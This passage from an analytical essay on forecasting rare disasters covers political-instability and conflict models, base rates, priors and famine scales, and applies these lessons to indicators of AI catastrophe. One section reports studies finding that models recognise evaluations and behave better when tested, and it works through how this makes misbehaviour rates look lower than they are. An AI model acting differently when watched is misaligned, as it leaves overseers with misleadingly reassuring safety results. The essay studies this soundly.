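The riskiest fifth contained 18 of the 21 onsets (86%), while a random fifth would have contained about four. This is a strong result, partly because the test covered every eligible country, including the near misses that the matched sample had left out.

The test's other figure, that 81% of stable country-years fell outside the riskiest fifth, is much less impressive. Any method that flags a fifth of the countries will leave about 80% of the stable ones unflagged, even if it picks at random. Precision was 7%, almost the same as in the illustrative 160-country example.

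The matched sample can also make a high score look more dangerous than it is. In that sample, 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth had an onset two years later. But onsets made up a quarter of the sample, compared with about 2% of real country-years. In the 1995–2004 test, the riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years, or 11%.

The test also relied on some hindsight. The imaginary analyst used only past data to weight each indicator, but the researchers had chosen the four indicators using data running to 2003. A real analyst in 1994 might have chosen others, perhaps including openness to trade. Only four of the 21 onsets were missing from the data used to choose the indicators. The model placed three of those four in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are far too few to establish 80% accuracy.

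Some errors would remain even with perfect indicators. Goldstone argues that a crisis needs both a fragile country and an event that sets it off, such as an assassination or a rigged election. A very stable country will survive such an event, while almost anything could start a crisis in a very fragile one. For countries in between, the outcome depends on events that nobody can foresee. All four indicators measure fragility, and most of them change slowly, so they give little idea of when a crisis will begin. When the researchers used data from four years before each onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75%.

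### What happened after 2004

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, *British Journal of Political Science*, 2019) reassessed the model over a longer period. The model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the same years the task force had used for its test. It performed relatively poorly in the more recent period.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s could not explain the decline on their own. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model treats full autocracy as the regime type with the lowest risk. Bowlsby and colleagues also found similar problems in two other forecasting efforts, one for nonviolent uprisings and one for armed conflict. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

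Another possible explanation is overfitting, which happens when a model fits accidental patterns in the data used to build it and then fails on new data. Choosing four indicators from dozens of candidates on the basis of 117 events creates that risk. But if overfitting were the only problem, we would expect fairly steady performance up to 2003 and a drop afterwards. It does not explain why the model did better in 1995–2004 than in the earlier decades that had also shaped it. Both problems may have contributed. Either way, a government would have seen the model perform best just when it was deciding whether to rely on it.

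One of the four indicators, state-led discrimination, failed for lack of current data. Researchers have not updated the data since 2009, according to *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021). Nobody can now run the 2010 model as its designers intended, even if the indicator predicts well.

### What simple models still achieve

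Baillie and colleagues therefore built two new models using only regularly updated public data. The models covered 176 countries from 1976 to 2017, with 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years, a base rate of 2.0%. One model forecasts one year ahead, and the second forecasts two years ahead.

They chose the indicators one at a time. In each of 200 rounds, they picked ten years at random from 1975 to 1999 and trained a model for each on the preceding 25 years. They kept the indicator with the best average score, then repeatedly added the one that improved the score most, until further additions made no significant difference. Both models ended up with the same three indicators: regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last crisis. The task force's model had also included regime type and infant mortality. This is good evidence that those two indicators were not chosen just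 because of one project's research design, although both projects used the same crisis data.

Baillie and colleagues scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve. On this measure, random ranking scores about the same as the base rate, so about 0.02 for the one-year model. They then tested both models on 2000–2015, years that had played no part in choosing the indicators:

| | Score for 1975–1999 | 95% confidence interval | Score for 2000–2015 |
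|---|---|---|---|
| One-year model | 0.108 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.078 |
| Two-year model | 0.115 | 0.03 to 0.20 | 0.084 |

Three public indicators still rank countries much better than chance, but both models' scores fell by more than a quarter. Baillie and colleagues note that the new scores are within the confidence intervals for the old ones and conclude that their models are not overfitted. But the intervals are so wide that a score could have fallen by half and stayed inside them. Part of the drop may also come from the measure, since precision-recall scores tend to fall when events become rarer, and political instability has become less common since the late 1960s. A crisis is about twice as likely within two years as within one, so random ranking would score about twice as high over two years, and the two-year model's slightly higher score is not evidence of greater skill.

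Using more indicators did not improve the forecasts. Baillie and colleagues also tried an automatic method that selected 11 indicators on average and chose a different set on each run. In 2000–2015, it scored 0.038 for one-year forecasts, half the simple model's score, and 0.084 for two-year forecasts, the same as the simple model. The models did about as well with 16 or 17 years of training data as with longer periods, as one would expect if older crises have become a poor guide to new ones.

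An indicator can predict a crisis without causing it. Infant mortality probably reflects how well a country meets its people's basic needs, and it correlates so strongly with life expectancy that a model that includes one gains little from adding the other. Some of the 38 rejected variables may likewise have been relevant but duplicated an indicator that the task force kept. An indicator that only reflects a country's underlying conditions can become less reliable if someone changes it directly. If a foreign vaccination campaign halved infant mortality in a fragile state, the model's risk estimate would fall even if the government were as weak as before.

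### Two conditions, applied to AI

The task force's record suggests trusting an indicator only if researchers selected it by checking it against known outcomes and the process that produces those outcomes has not changed since. The 2010 model at least partly met the first condition, but its performance still declined because the causes of instability changed.

No indicator of AI catastrophe has been checked against past catastrophes, because there haven't been any, so nobody can calculate its recall or false-alarm rate. Researchers instead choose indicators by reasoning about how a disaster might happen, and some of that reasoning is sound. For example, if a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, it can't contribute to an engineered pandemic in that way. A reliable test of that ability could therefore rule out one route to disaster without any data on past pandemics. The test could not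 show how likely a pandemic becomes once a model has the ability.

However, reasoning is a less reliable way to choose indicators than it seems. The variables the task force rejected also came from serious theories and experienced experts. If its researchers had built a dashboard from everything that sounded relevant, most of the variables on it would have added nothing to the forecast. AI dashboards could easily have this problem, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together as models improve, so ten benchmarks may provide little more information than one.

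A partial solution is to choose indicators that predict smaller harms. A company could record the results of every safety test before it releases a model, count the incidents per million tasks afterwards, and keep the tests that predicted them. These tests would predict harms such as deleted files and deceived users, but they would predict a catastrophe only if it had the same causes.

The stability condition looks even harder to meet. The task force's model weakened within about a decade of its best years, even though countries change slowly. Baillie and colleagues needed 16 or 17 years of data, whereas chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for only four. The task force left out countries less than two years old for lack of data, and a similar rule would exclude nearly every AI model that people use today.

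### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can stop being useful because it saturates, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, or because it turns out to be faulty. For example, OpenAI released *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects, in August 2024 as a more reliable version of an older benchmark. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

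Having seen the answers raises a model's score, while faulty tests that reject correct solutions lower it. An outsider who sees only the total can't tell which error is larger. The benchmark was useful for about 18 months, much less time than the task force needed to collect the 21 onsets for its test.

Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. If models do badly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, that is good evidence that they would be of little help to an attacker. A high score removes that reassurance, but if the test uses only written questions, it doesn't prove that a novice could do the work with the model's help. The company then needs a harder test, whose results won't be comparable with the old ones. Epoch's capability index can't link the two sets of results, because it measures only general ability. A company may face the same difficulty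 with its own safety threshold, even if the threshold is worded clearly enough to test.

Developers also have a reason to raise benchmark scores directly, because good scores attract customers. Governments try to reduce infant mortality for its own sake, and hardly any would do it to look better in a conflict forecast. Benchmark scores are therefore more likely than infant mortality to become unreliable as indicators.

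### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

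A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers also found causal evidence that models behave better when they know they are being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

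Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks it takes to be real and in 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8.2%. If its successor misbehaves at the same rates but recognises 80% of the tests, they will measure 2.8%. The indicator has fallen by about two thirds, although both models misbehave 10% of the time in real use. Models are likely to get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, which would make the indicator more reassuring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models in general are getting harder to oversee.

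If an AI indicator fails because models recognise the tests, its results may look better than before. The political indicators did not have this problem, because a country's infant mortality does not change when a forecaster looks at it. When the task force's model became less accurate, it missed crises that could be counted afterwards, so Bowlsby and colleagues could measure the decline.

### How far repeated testing helps

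AI evaluators do have one large advantage over political scientists in that they can easily repeat their tests. Baillie and colleagues estimate that the Central African Republic had a 30% risk of a crisis within two years of 2002, and that the risk would have been only 3% if it had been a democracy, but nobody can rerun the country's history to check. An evaluator can run the same AI model thousands of times, change one feature of the situation and measure the difference. Evaluators can also remove clues that a task is a test, compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and repeat the comparison for every new version. They could discover within weeks that an indicator had stopped working, whereas political scientists had to wait years for enough crises to tell.

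This is a good answer to much of the worry about stability. If the relationship between a test and real behaviour keeps changing, frequent checks can keep up with it, provided that companies share enough data on real use. Frequent checks also make it quite practical to choose indicators for common, minor harms.

Repeated testing is much less useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters than of common failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A failure rate at that limit would mean a million failures in a billion real tasks. Evaluators can lower the limit by running more tests without a failure, but only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently in them. Even then, repeated tests can measure how often a model disobeys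 an instruction, but not how often that kind of disobedience would cause mass deaths.

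## False alarms when the event is rare or has never happened

A forecaster needs a base rate to estimate how often an AI failure would lead to mass deaths, and the wrong base rate can make an otherwise good model inaccurate. The State Failure Task Force used the wrong base rate in the 1990s.

### Brazil at 72%

The task force built its early models from every state failure in its data plus a random sample of cases without one. As in its later matched sample, failures were much more common in the sample than in the world, so the models' probabilities were right only for the sample. King (2005), in *State Failure*, notes that the task force reported a 72% probability that Brazil would fail when its model, correctly interpreted, gave 11%, and a 45% probability for Somalia when the correct figure was 4%.

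The correction is simple in odds:

true odds = stated odds × (odds of failure in the world ÷ odds of failure in the sample)

If 2% of real cases are failures but a researcher samples equal numbers of failures and non-failures, the odds of failure are 1:49 in the world and 1:1 in the sample. Odds estimated from the sample are therefore 49 times too high, and an estimated probability of 72% should be 5%. The task force's estimated odds were about 21 times too high. A sample with three stable cases for every failure would produce that error if about 1.6% of real cases were failures.

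Dividing all the odds by the same number does not change the order of the countries. It also doesn't change recall, which is a share of failures only, or the false-alarm rate, which is a share of non-failures only. The task force's model could therefore be good at telling failures from non-failures while its probabilities were badly wrong. King and Zeng ranked their improvements to the model by how much each changed the results, and they put this correction first, ahead of replacing the regression with neural networks.

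The error also affected the alarm threshold. The task force raised an alarm when the stated probability exceeded 26%, which is 1.6% after correction. Under the cost-loss rule, a threshold of 1.6% makes sense if missing a failure is about 60 times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng suspect that the task force may have meant to use a ratio of three. They add that people in a country at risk might consider even 60 too low, and suggest asking policymakers what ratio they would choose.

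*Catching the trigger*, a Hague Centre for Strategic Studies study of conflict between states, still uses a sample that is half peaceful and half not, with 9,736 cases in all. One of its main measures is average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. If the test data have the same mix, random ranking would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 would be poor. On the data that Baillie and colleagues used, random ranking would score about 0.02, and a score of 0.6 would be exceptionally good.

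### How VIEWS forecasts deaths

VIEWS, the conflict forecasting system, avoids this problem by using data on every country in every month. It also tries to predict how many people will die in the fighting, which is harder than predicting whether a war will start. VIEWS trains several models to predict later deaths from earlier conditions, using monthly death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and other data, such as protests and geography. It then combines the models' results into one forecast for each country and future month. For Africa and the Middle East, it also makes forecasts for squares about 55 kilometres across.

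*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of monthly death counts for countries are zero, as are 99% of those for the small squares. When most counts are zero, a single expected number of deaths is a poor warning. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both give an expected 1.2 deaths, but only the first describes a possible massacre. The organisers therefore asked entrants for probabilities across the full range of possible death counts. Thirteen teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

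The main score measures how far the forecast probabilities lie from the number of people who actually died. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single number the score is just the size of the error. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 101 people die |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: 90% chance of no deaths, 10% chance of 101 | 1 | 82 |
| Alarmed: 50% chance of no deaths, 50% chance of 120 | 30 | 30 |

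In their example, one place is quiet and the other has 101 deaths, and the alarmed forecast gets the better average score, 30 against 41 (lower is better). But 87% of real months are quiet, and with that mix the calm forecast would win, with about 12 against 30. The alarmed forecast does better only if more than 36% of months are violent. Like the tornado forecaster who always says "no tornado", a forecaster who wants a good average score in mostly peaceful countries should therefore rarely sound alarmed.

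### Simple baselines are hard to beat

The organisers also scored some very simple forecasts to give the entrants something to beat. The preprint, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), reports how these would have done at country level in earlier years:

| Simple forecast | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
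| Same as the latest known month | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Drawn from the country's last 12 months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Drawn from all countries' last 20 years | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

Forecasts based on a country's recent past worked very well in a calm year such as 2019. In 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they did worse than predicting no deaths anywhere. The best of the four forecasts that year treated every country alike, though its lead was tiny. The score of 679 in 2023 reflects the opposite error, predicting too many deaths. That forecast repeated the death counts of October 2022 throughout 2023, and the most likely cause of the error is the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which was extremely deadly in autumn 2022 but ended with a truce that November.

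More sophisticated methods have had trouble beating these baselines. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. In the 2023/24 challenge, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a baseline that draws on the past 12 months was leading both the country and the local rankings in February 2025, partway through the forecast year. A model that tracks how countries move between levels of conflict was close behind at country level.

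Conflict forecasting still has some value. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares two models, a neural network called HydraNet and the 2020 version of VIEWS, with a baseline that predicts no change. Both models did much better than the baseline on almost every measure. The partial exception was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which rewards cautious forecasts like the baseline's. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, who helped to run the earlier contest, also argue that complex models, and especially combinations of them, are probably picking up a real signal. The evidence is consistent if models are fairly good at ranking places by risk but poor at predicting when the number of deaths will jump.

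HydraNet also beat VIEWS at ranking, although it used only the pattern of past violence and no political or economic indicators. Past violence seems to contain most of the information forecasters can currently use, so the real test is how well they can forecast violence in countries that have had none.

### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how much harder it is to predict conflict in those countries. They counted a conflict as starting in any month with at least one death in fighting after a month with none. By this very low standard, there were 2,112 onsets between 1989 and August 2020, almost 90% of them within two years of the previous conflict. The chance that fighting resumes in the next month is close to 40% just after it stops, but about 0.2% after ten quiet years, some 200 times lower.

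Their model uses two kinds of information. One is conflict history, which consists of the time since the last death in fighting and since the last months with at least 50 and 500 deaths. The other is news. Software sorted the words of more than four million articles into 30 topics, such as terrorism, trade and religion, and measured how much of each country's coverage fell under each topic. To test the model fairly, Mueller and Rauh trained it only on data available at the time, forecast the next month, added that month's data and repeated the process from 2005 to 2020. The AUC came out as follows:

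| Information used | All countries at peace | No deaths for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Readers could not tell from Mueller and Rauh's overall score of 0.92 alone that the history model was little better than a coin toss in countries with a long peace. News coverage made the forecast useful there. For example, the terrorism topic took up almost twice its usual share of coverage in the month before conflict broke out in these countries, while stories about trade and the economy became rarer.

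To decide when an alarm is worth acting on, Mueller and Rauh assumed that a conflict costs $100 billion and that a month of prevention costs $1 billion and works one time in four. An intervention before a real onset avoids $25 billion on average, so under the cost-loss rule, intervening is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 4%. In their data, the threshold with the lowest total cost was 4.7%. At that threshold, there would have been about 25 interventions a month, 16% of them just before an onset.

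That 16% is the model's precision. Its recall at this threshold is roughly 70%, if the 2,112 onsets were evenly spread over time. In that case, about 1,040 of them would fall in the test period, and the model caught about 750 (25 alarms a month for 187 months, 16% of them correct). The table compares these results with those of the task force's 2010 model. The last row is an illustration that assumes a model catches 70% of onsets in long-peaceful countries with a false-alarm rate of 25%, which is about what an AUC of 0.79 allows.

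| | Base rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force model, riskiest fifth, 1995–2004 | 1.7% a year | 86% | 7% |
| Mueller and Rauh, all onsets, 2005–2020 | about 3% a month | about 70% | 16% |
| Illustration, after ten years of peace | 0.2% a month | 70% | 0.6% |

With both real models, the event was four or five times as likely after an alarm as its base rate. The task force was predicting much larger crises, so the 16% isn't a sign that Mueller and Rauh's model is better. In the illustration, only about one alarm in 180 would come just before an onset. A government could react only to the most extreme scores, but it would then miss more of the new wars.

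Some of the false alarms were partly right. The model showed a high risk for Lesotho in 2014, and although the Uppsala data record no onset there that year, soldiers fired shots in August during an apparent coup attempt. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimated risk was above the threshold long before violence broke out. Each of those early months counts as a false alarm, even though a government might have used the time well. The misses are harder to excuse. The model gave no warning of the violence in Belarus in August 2020, and its estimate jumped only afterwards, when Belarus had a recent history of conflict.

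*The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) summarises a European Union workshop where experts reported that machine learning still predicts conflict best in unstable regions and struggles to predict new conflicts in peaceful societies.

### How a broad definition flatters a score

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.95 for a model that uses data on conflict, the economy, governance and news coverage. But the base rate in its data is 11.4%, almost six times that of the crises the task force studied. The data cover 265 countries and territories and contain 662 "instability events" in 5,830 country-years.

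The choice of event and period can greatly change the base rate. For example, about 13% of monthly country counts of conflict deaths in the VIEWS data are above zero. But *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) finds that 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death in the twelve months to July 2025. Predicting whether a country will have a conflict death this year is much easier than predicting whether it will have a new war next month.

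Broad definitions often bring in easier cases, which can raise the AUC even though a higher base rate doesn't do so by itself. If the events include renewed or continuing unrest, the model can score well by recognising countries that are already unstable. Mueller and Rauh's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.92 when such countries were included. There are also only about 195 sovereign states, so a list of 265 must include many small territories where instability is very unlikely. Population size was among the model's key predictors, which suggests that some of its skill may come from telling large countries from small ones.

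The broad definition also makes the alarms more precise. An AUC of 0.95 is compatible with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With those two figures fixed, precision depends entirely on the event:

| Event | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Broad instability, as in the 2026 preprint | 11.4% | 52% |
| A major crisis, as defined by the task force | 2% | 15% |
| A new conflict after a long peace, in a given month | 0.2% | 1.7% |

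A minister who takes "0.95" as a measure of how well the model predicts new civil wars would therefore expect far too much. Even the 1.7% is optimistic, because it holds only if the model ranks the hardest cases as well as it ranks the easy ones.

### An event with no past cases

All these models learned from hundreds or thousands of real events. Even a country with no recent violence resembles others that had none before a war began. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so the only direct evidence of how often one might happen is the time that has passed without one.

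The rule of thumb that limits a model's failure rate after 3,000 clean tests also works for quiet years. Statisticians call it the rule of three. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, this gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher risk would have made such a long quiet spell surprising. With only a few years the approximation is too rough, so the table uses the exact formula:

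| Quiet years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without a catastrophe. That record rules out only a yearly risk above 53%, which hardly anyone has proposed. Confirming a yearly risk as low as AIRO's 0.01% in this way would take 30,000 years. Counting in months doesn't help, because 48 months without a catastrophe limit the monthly risk to about 6%, which compounds to the same 53% a year.

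The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, but AI models have become much more capable. Four years without a catastrophe when models were weaker are therefore even less reassuring about the next four.

Years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 66% if the risk is 10% and nearly 100% if it is 0.01%. After four such years, the person should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 60%.

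### One alarm, two meanings

A hypothetical alarm for AI catastrophe with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, both invented figures, would be better than most real warning systems. It would sound 18 times as often before a catastrophe as in a quiet year.

Two people hear the alarm. One accepts AIRO's forecast of 0.01% for the next 12 months. The other is a pessimist who, purely for illustration, puts the risk at 10% a year. Statisticians call such a starting estimate a prior. Bayes' rule then gives the following expected counts for 100,000 imaginary years:

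| | Prior of 0.01% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 10 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 9 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Probability of catastrophe after an alarm | 0.18% | 67% |
| Probability of catastrophe without an alarm | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The alarm gives both people the same evidence, multiplying their odds of a catastrophe by 18. But because they started from different estimates, one still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely and the other now expects it. A pessimist who hears no alarm puts the chance at 1.2%, which is higher than the estimate of someone with AIRO's prior who does hear one.

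Many positions fall between these two. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and describes his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is about 1% a year, and the alarm would raise it to 15%. AIRO's own forecasts imply 0.14% a year for late 2027 to 2030, which the same alarm would raise to about 2.5%.

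A government that doesn't know whom to believe can average the priors, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If it gives the pessimist a 10% weight and AIRO 90%, its prior is about 1%, and the alarm raises that to 15%. Almost all of that 1% comes from the pessimist, so it would hardly change if AIRO's figure were ten times lower, but it would nearly double if the government doubled the pessimist's weight. The government should therefore focus on deciding how much weight to give the high estimates rather than on refining the low ones.

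The false-alarm rate also has to be given for a specific period. An alarm with a 5% rate per year sounds falsely about once in 20 years. AIRO's models make new forecasts every week, and an alarm with a 5% rate per weekly reading would sound falsely two or three times a year.

### What each of them should do

A precaution is worth triggering by alarm only if its cost-loss ratio lies between the probability without an alarm and the probability after one. For the two priors, this gives:

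| Cost of acting ÷ loss avoided | Prior of 0.01% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001% | Always act | Always act |
| 0.001% to 0.18% | Act on the alarm | Always act |
| 0.18% to 1.2% | Never act | Always act |
| 1.2% to 67% | Never act | Act on the alarm |
| Above 67% | Never act | Never act |

No row has "act on the alarm" in both columns, so whatever the precaution costs, at least one of the two has already decided what to do before the alarm sounds. The alarm can be very useful to each of them for different precautions, but it cannot settle their argument about any single precaution.

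As a rough estimate, the smallest event that counts as an AI catastrophe would kill about 820 million people. At the $2.2 million per death that AIRO uses to compare deaths with economic damage, the loss would be about $1,800 trillion. If a precaution cost $1 trillion and worked completely, the ratio of its cost to the loss it prevented would be 0.06%, so even someone with AIRO's prior should take it once the alarm sounded. If it prevented only one catastrophe in ten, the ratio would be 0.6%. The pessimist would then take it without waiting for an alarm, while someone with AIRO's prior would reject it even after one.

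The case for spending $1 trillion in response to an alarm that is wrong more than 99% of the time depends heavily on the prior. If the true prior were 0.001% instead of 0.01%, even the fully effective precaution would no longer be worthwhile.

### Can a causal account replace the base rate?

One reply is that people can estimate the risk of a disaster without past cases if they understand how it would happen. Engineers estimate the risk of an accident at a new type of nuclear reactor before one has melted down. They list the failures that would have to coincide, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. An AI researcher could do the same for an engineered pandemic, for example.

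The reactor engineers have an advantage, however, because pumps and valves have failed many times, so their failure rates are well known. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires five steps, and that experts can say only that each has a probability between 10% and 30%, given the steps before it. The probability of all five is then anywhere from 0.001% to 0.24%, a 243-fold range, because the threefold uncertainty in each estimate multiplies across the five steps.

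Conflict research partly tests the reply. Economists have good evidence that changes in commodity prices affect the risk of civil conflict, so Mueller and Rauh tried to forecast outbreaks using the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by each country's exports. The prices had some predictive power, but much less than conflict history, and adding them to the main model did not consistently improve it. A real cause may account for only a small part of the differences between countries, and Mueller and Rauh conclude that causes of conflict are typically not good predictors of it.

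This doesn't refute the reply entirely. Mueller and Rauh tested whether knowing a cause helps pick out the right country and month, whereas the AI argument is about the overall level of risk. A causal account can also justify a large change in the prior. If AI models became able to do a step that had always stopped amateurs from making a pathogen, it would be foolish to keep the old estimate just because nothing had happened before. Causal knowledge also helps people choose precautions that work, so acting is worthwhile at a lower probability. But it is much less useful for deciding whether the prior should be 0.01% or 1%, and the response to an alarm depends on that difference.

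### Learning from smaller events

A more promising reply is that forecasters can use smaller disasters in place of catastrophes that haven't happened. In war, small events predict large ones. When Mueller and Rauh forecast outbreaks with at least 50 deaths in a month, they added the current number of deaths to the model because low-level violence is a strong sign that worse violence is about to start. Smaller AI incidents might help predict a catastrophe in the same way.

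However, the researchers know that small clashes can turn into large wars because it has happened many times. Nobody has seen a small AI incident grow into a catastrophe, so any link between the two is an assumption. Suppose that AI caused one event a year that killed at least 100 people. If such events became ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in deaths, an event with 820 million deaths would happen about once in 8 million years. If they became only three times rarer, it would happen about once in 2,000 years. Telling these patterns apart would take a long record of small events.

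A precursor is also of little help in predicting the timing and scale of an event. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine had a precursor, since fighting had continued in the east of the country since 2014. But anyone forecasting from the previous 12 months of deaths would have predicted another year of minor clashes.

Smaller events are more useful for testing forecasters. Suppose the pessimist says there is a 50% chance each year of an AI-caused disaster that kills 1,000 people, and the optimist says 2%. If three years pass without one, someone who began undecided should be 88% confident in the optimist. Three years without a full catastrophe would make the same person only 58% confident in the optimist. If the smaller disaster happened in the first year, that person should be 96% confident in the pessimist.

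Researchers could soon start to score AIRO's six-month forecasts of smaller harms in this way. A fair test would require both sides to record their predictions in advance and agree on what counts as AI-caused. The test would also work only for dangers that produce smaller disasters first. A pessimist who expects an AI system to behave well until it is powerful enough to seize control would predict few smaller disasters, so three years without many of them would be no evidence against that view.

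## Grading severity against a threshold

Scoring a forecast of harm requires agreement on how bad an outcome must be to count. Hunger analysts have shared a scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), since 2004. Aid agencies use it to allocate more than $6 billion a year, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. Its top grade has numerical thresholds, and researchers have checked projections that use the scale against what followed. One think tank has proposed a severity scale for AI, but its top grade has no numerical thresholds, and researchers have not checked projections that use it against outcomes.

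### Five phases, and three tests for famine

FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, a guide from the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, describes how households live in each phase. USAID (2023), the American aid agency that funded the network, gives the rates of acute malnutrition and death that analysts expect:

| Phase | Situation of households | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people a day |
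|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meet their basic needs without unusual measures | – | – |
| 2 Stressed | Have just enough food but can't afford some other essentials | 5–10% | – |
| 3 Crisis | Have gaps in their food, or avoid them only by using up essential assets | 10–15% | – |
| 4 Emergency | Have large gaps, or avoid them only by emergency measures | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5 Famine | Have an extreme lack of food, with starvation and destitution | at least 30% | at least 2 |

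An area is in a given phase if at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. A district of a million people with 19% in Phase 3 (crisis) therefore counts as Phase 2, and the map doesn't show the 190,000 people in crisis. In a district of 10,000, 2,000 people in crisis are enough to raise the grade to Phase 3.

To be classified as in famine, an area must pass three tests: at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a town of 100,000, that death rate means 20 deaths a day, which would kill about 7% of the population in a year. Analysts classify famine "with solid evidence" if they have clear evidence on all three tests. They classify it "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence on two and other evidence suggests that the area probably passes the third.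 Both labels mean the same severity.

### How analysts project a phase

FEWS NET began in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. Its analysts publish eight-month projections every February, June and October. According to FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections*, they grade current conditions, make assumptions about rainfall, prices, conflict and the like, and work out how these would affect poor households' income and food. They then choose a phase for the households and for the area as a whole. Finally, they list events that could change the result.

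The map shows the phase in the most likely scenario, without its probability. If analysts gave an area a 60% chance of Phase 4 and a 40% chance of famine, the map would show Phase 4, just as it would if the chance of famine were 1%. FEWS NET therefore has a separate "risk of famine" warning. Under the guidance in FEWS NET (2023), analysts use it when a credible alternative scenario would end in famine within the projection period. They don't use it for permanent dangers, such as the possibility of a severe drought in the Horn of Africa some day.

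### How often the projections are right

Researchers usually check a projection against the phase that the same organisation later assigns for that period. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) did this for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020, using grid squares half a degree across. The projections were right 84% of the time. Accuracy dropped sharply as food insecurity got worse, and analysts tended to project a worse phase than the one that followed.

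*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network food security projections* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) found a score of 78% for 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 onwards. This is lower than Backer and Billing's score, although the projections were shorter-range and might have been expected to score higher. The difference doesn't show that FEWS NET got worse, because the two studies also divided up the land differently. Backer and Billing used a grid, on which a large area fills many squares. Bertetti and colleagues overlaid districts on zones where people make a living in similar ways, and counted each resulting area once whatever its size. If large areas are calmer than average, the grid produces a higher score from the same projections.

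Bertetti and colleagues also scored a rule that simply repeats the last known phase. It was right about 76% of the time (the paper prints 0.76%, evidently a slip). Two percentage points look like a poor return on so much analysis, but the rule can never warn of a deterioration, and overall accuracy hardly penalises it for that. Suppose that 76 of 100 areas keep their phase and 24 change:

| Forecaster | Right about unchanged areas | Right about changed areas | Overall accuracy |
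|---|---|---|---|
| No-change rule | 76 of 76 | 0 of 24 | 76% |
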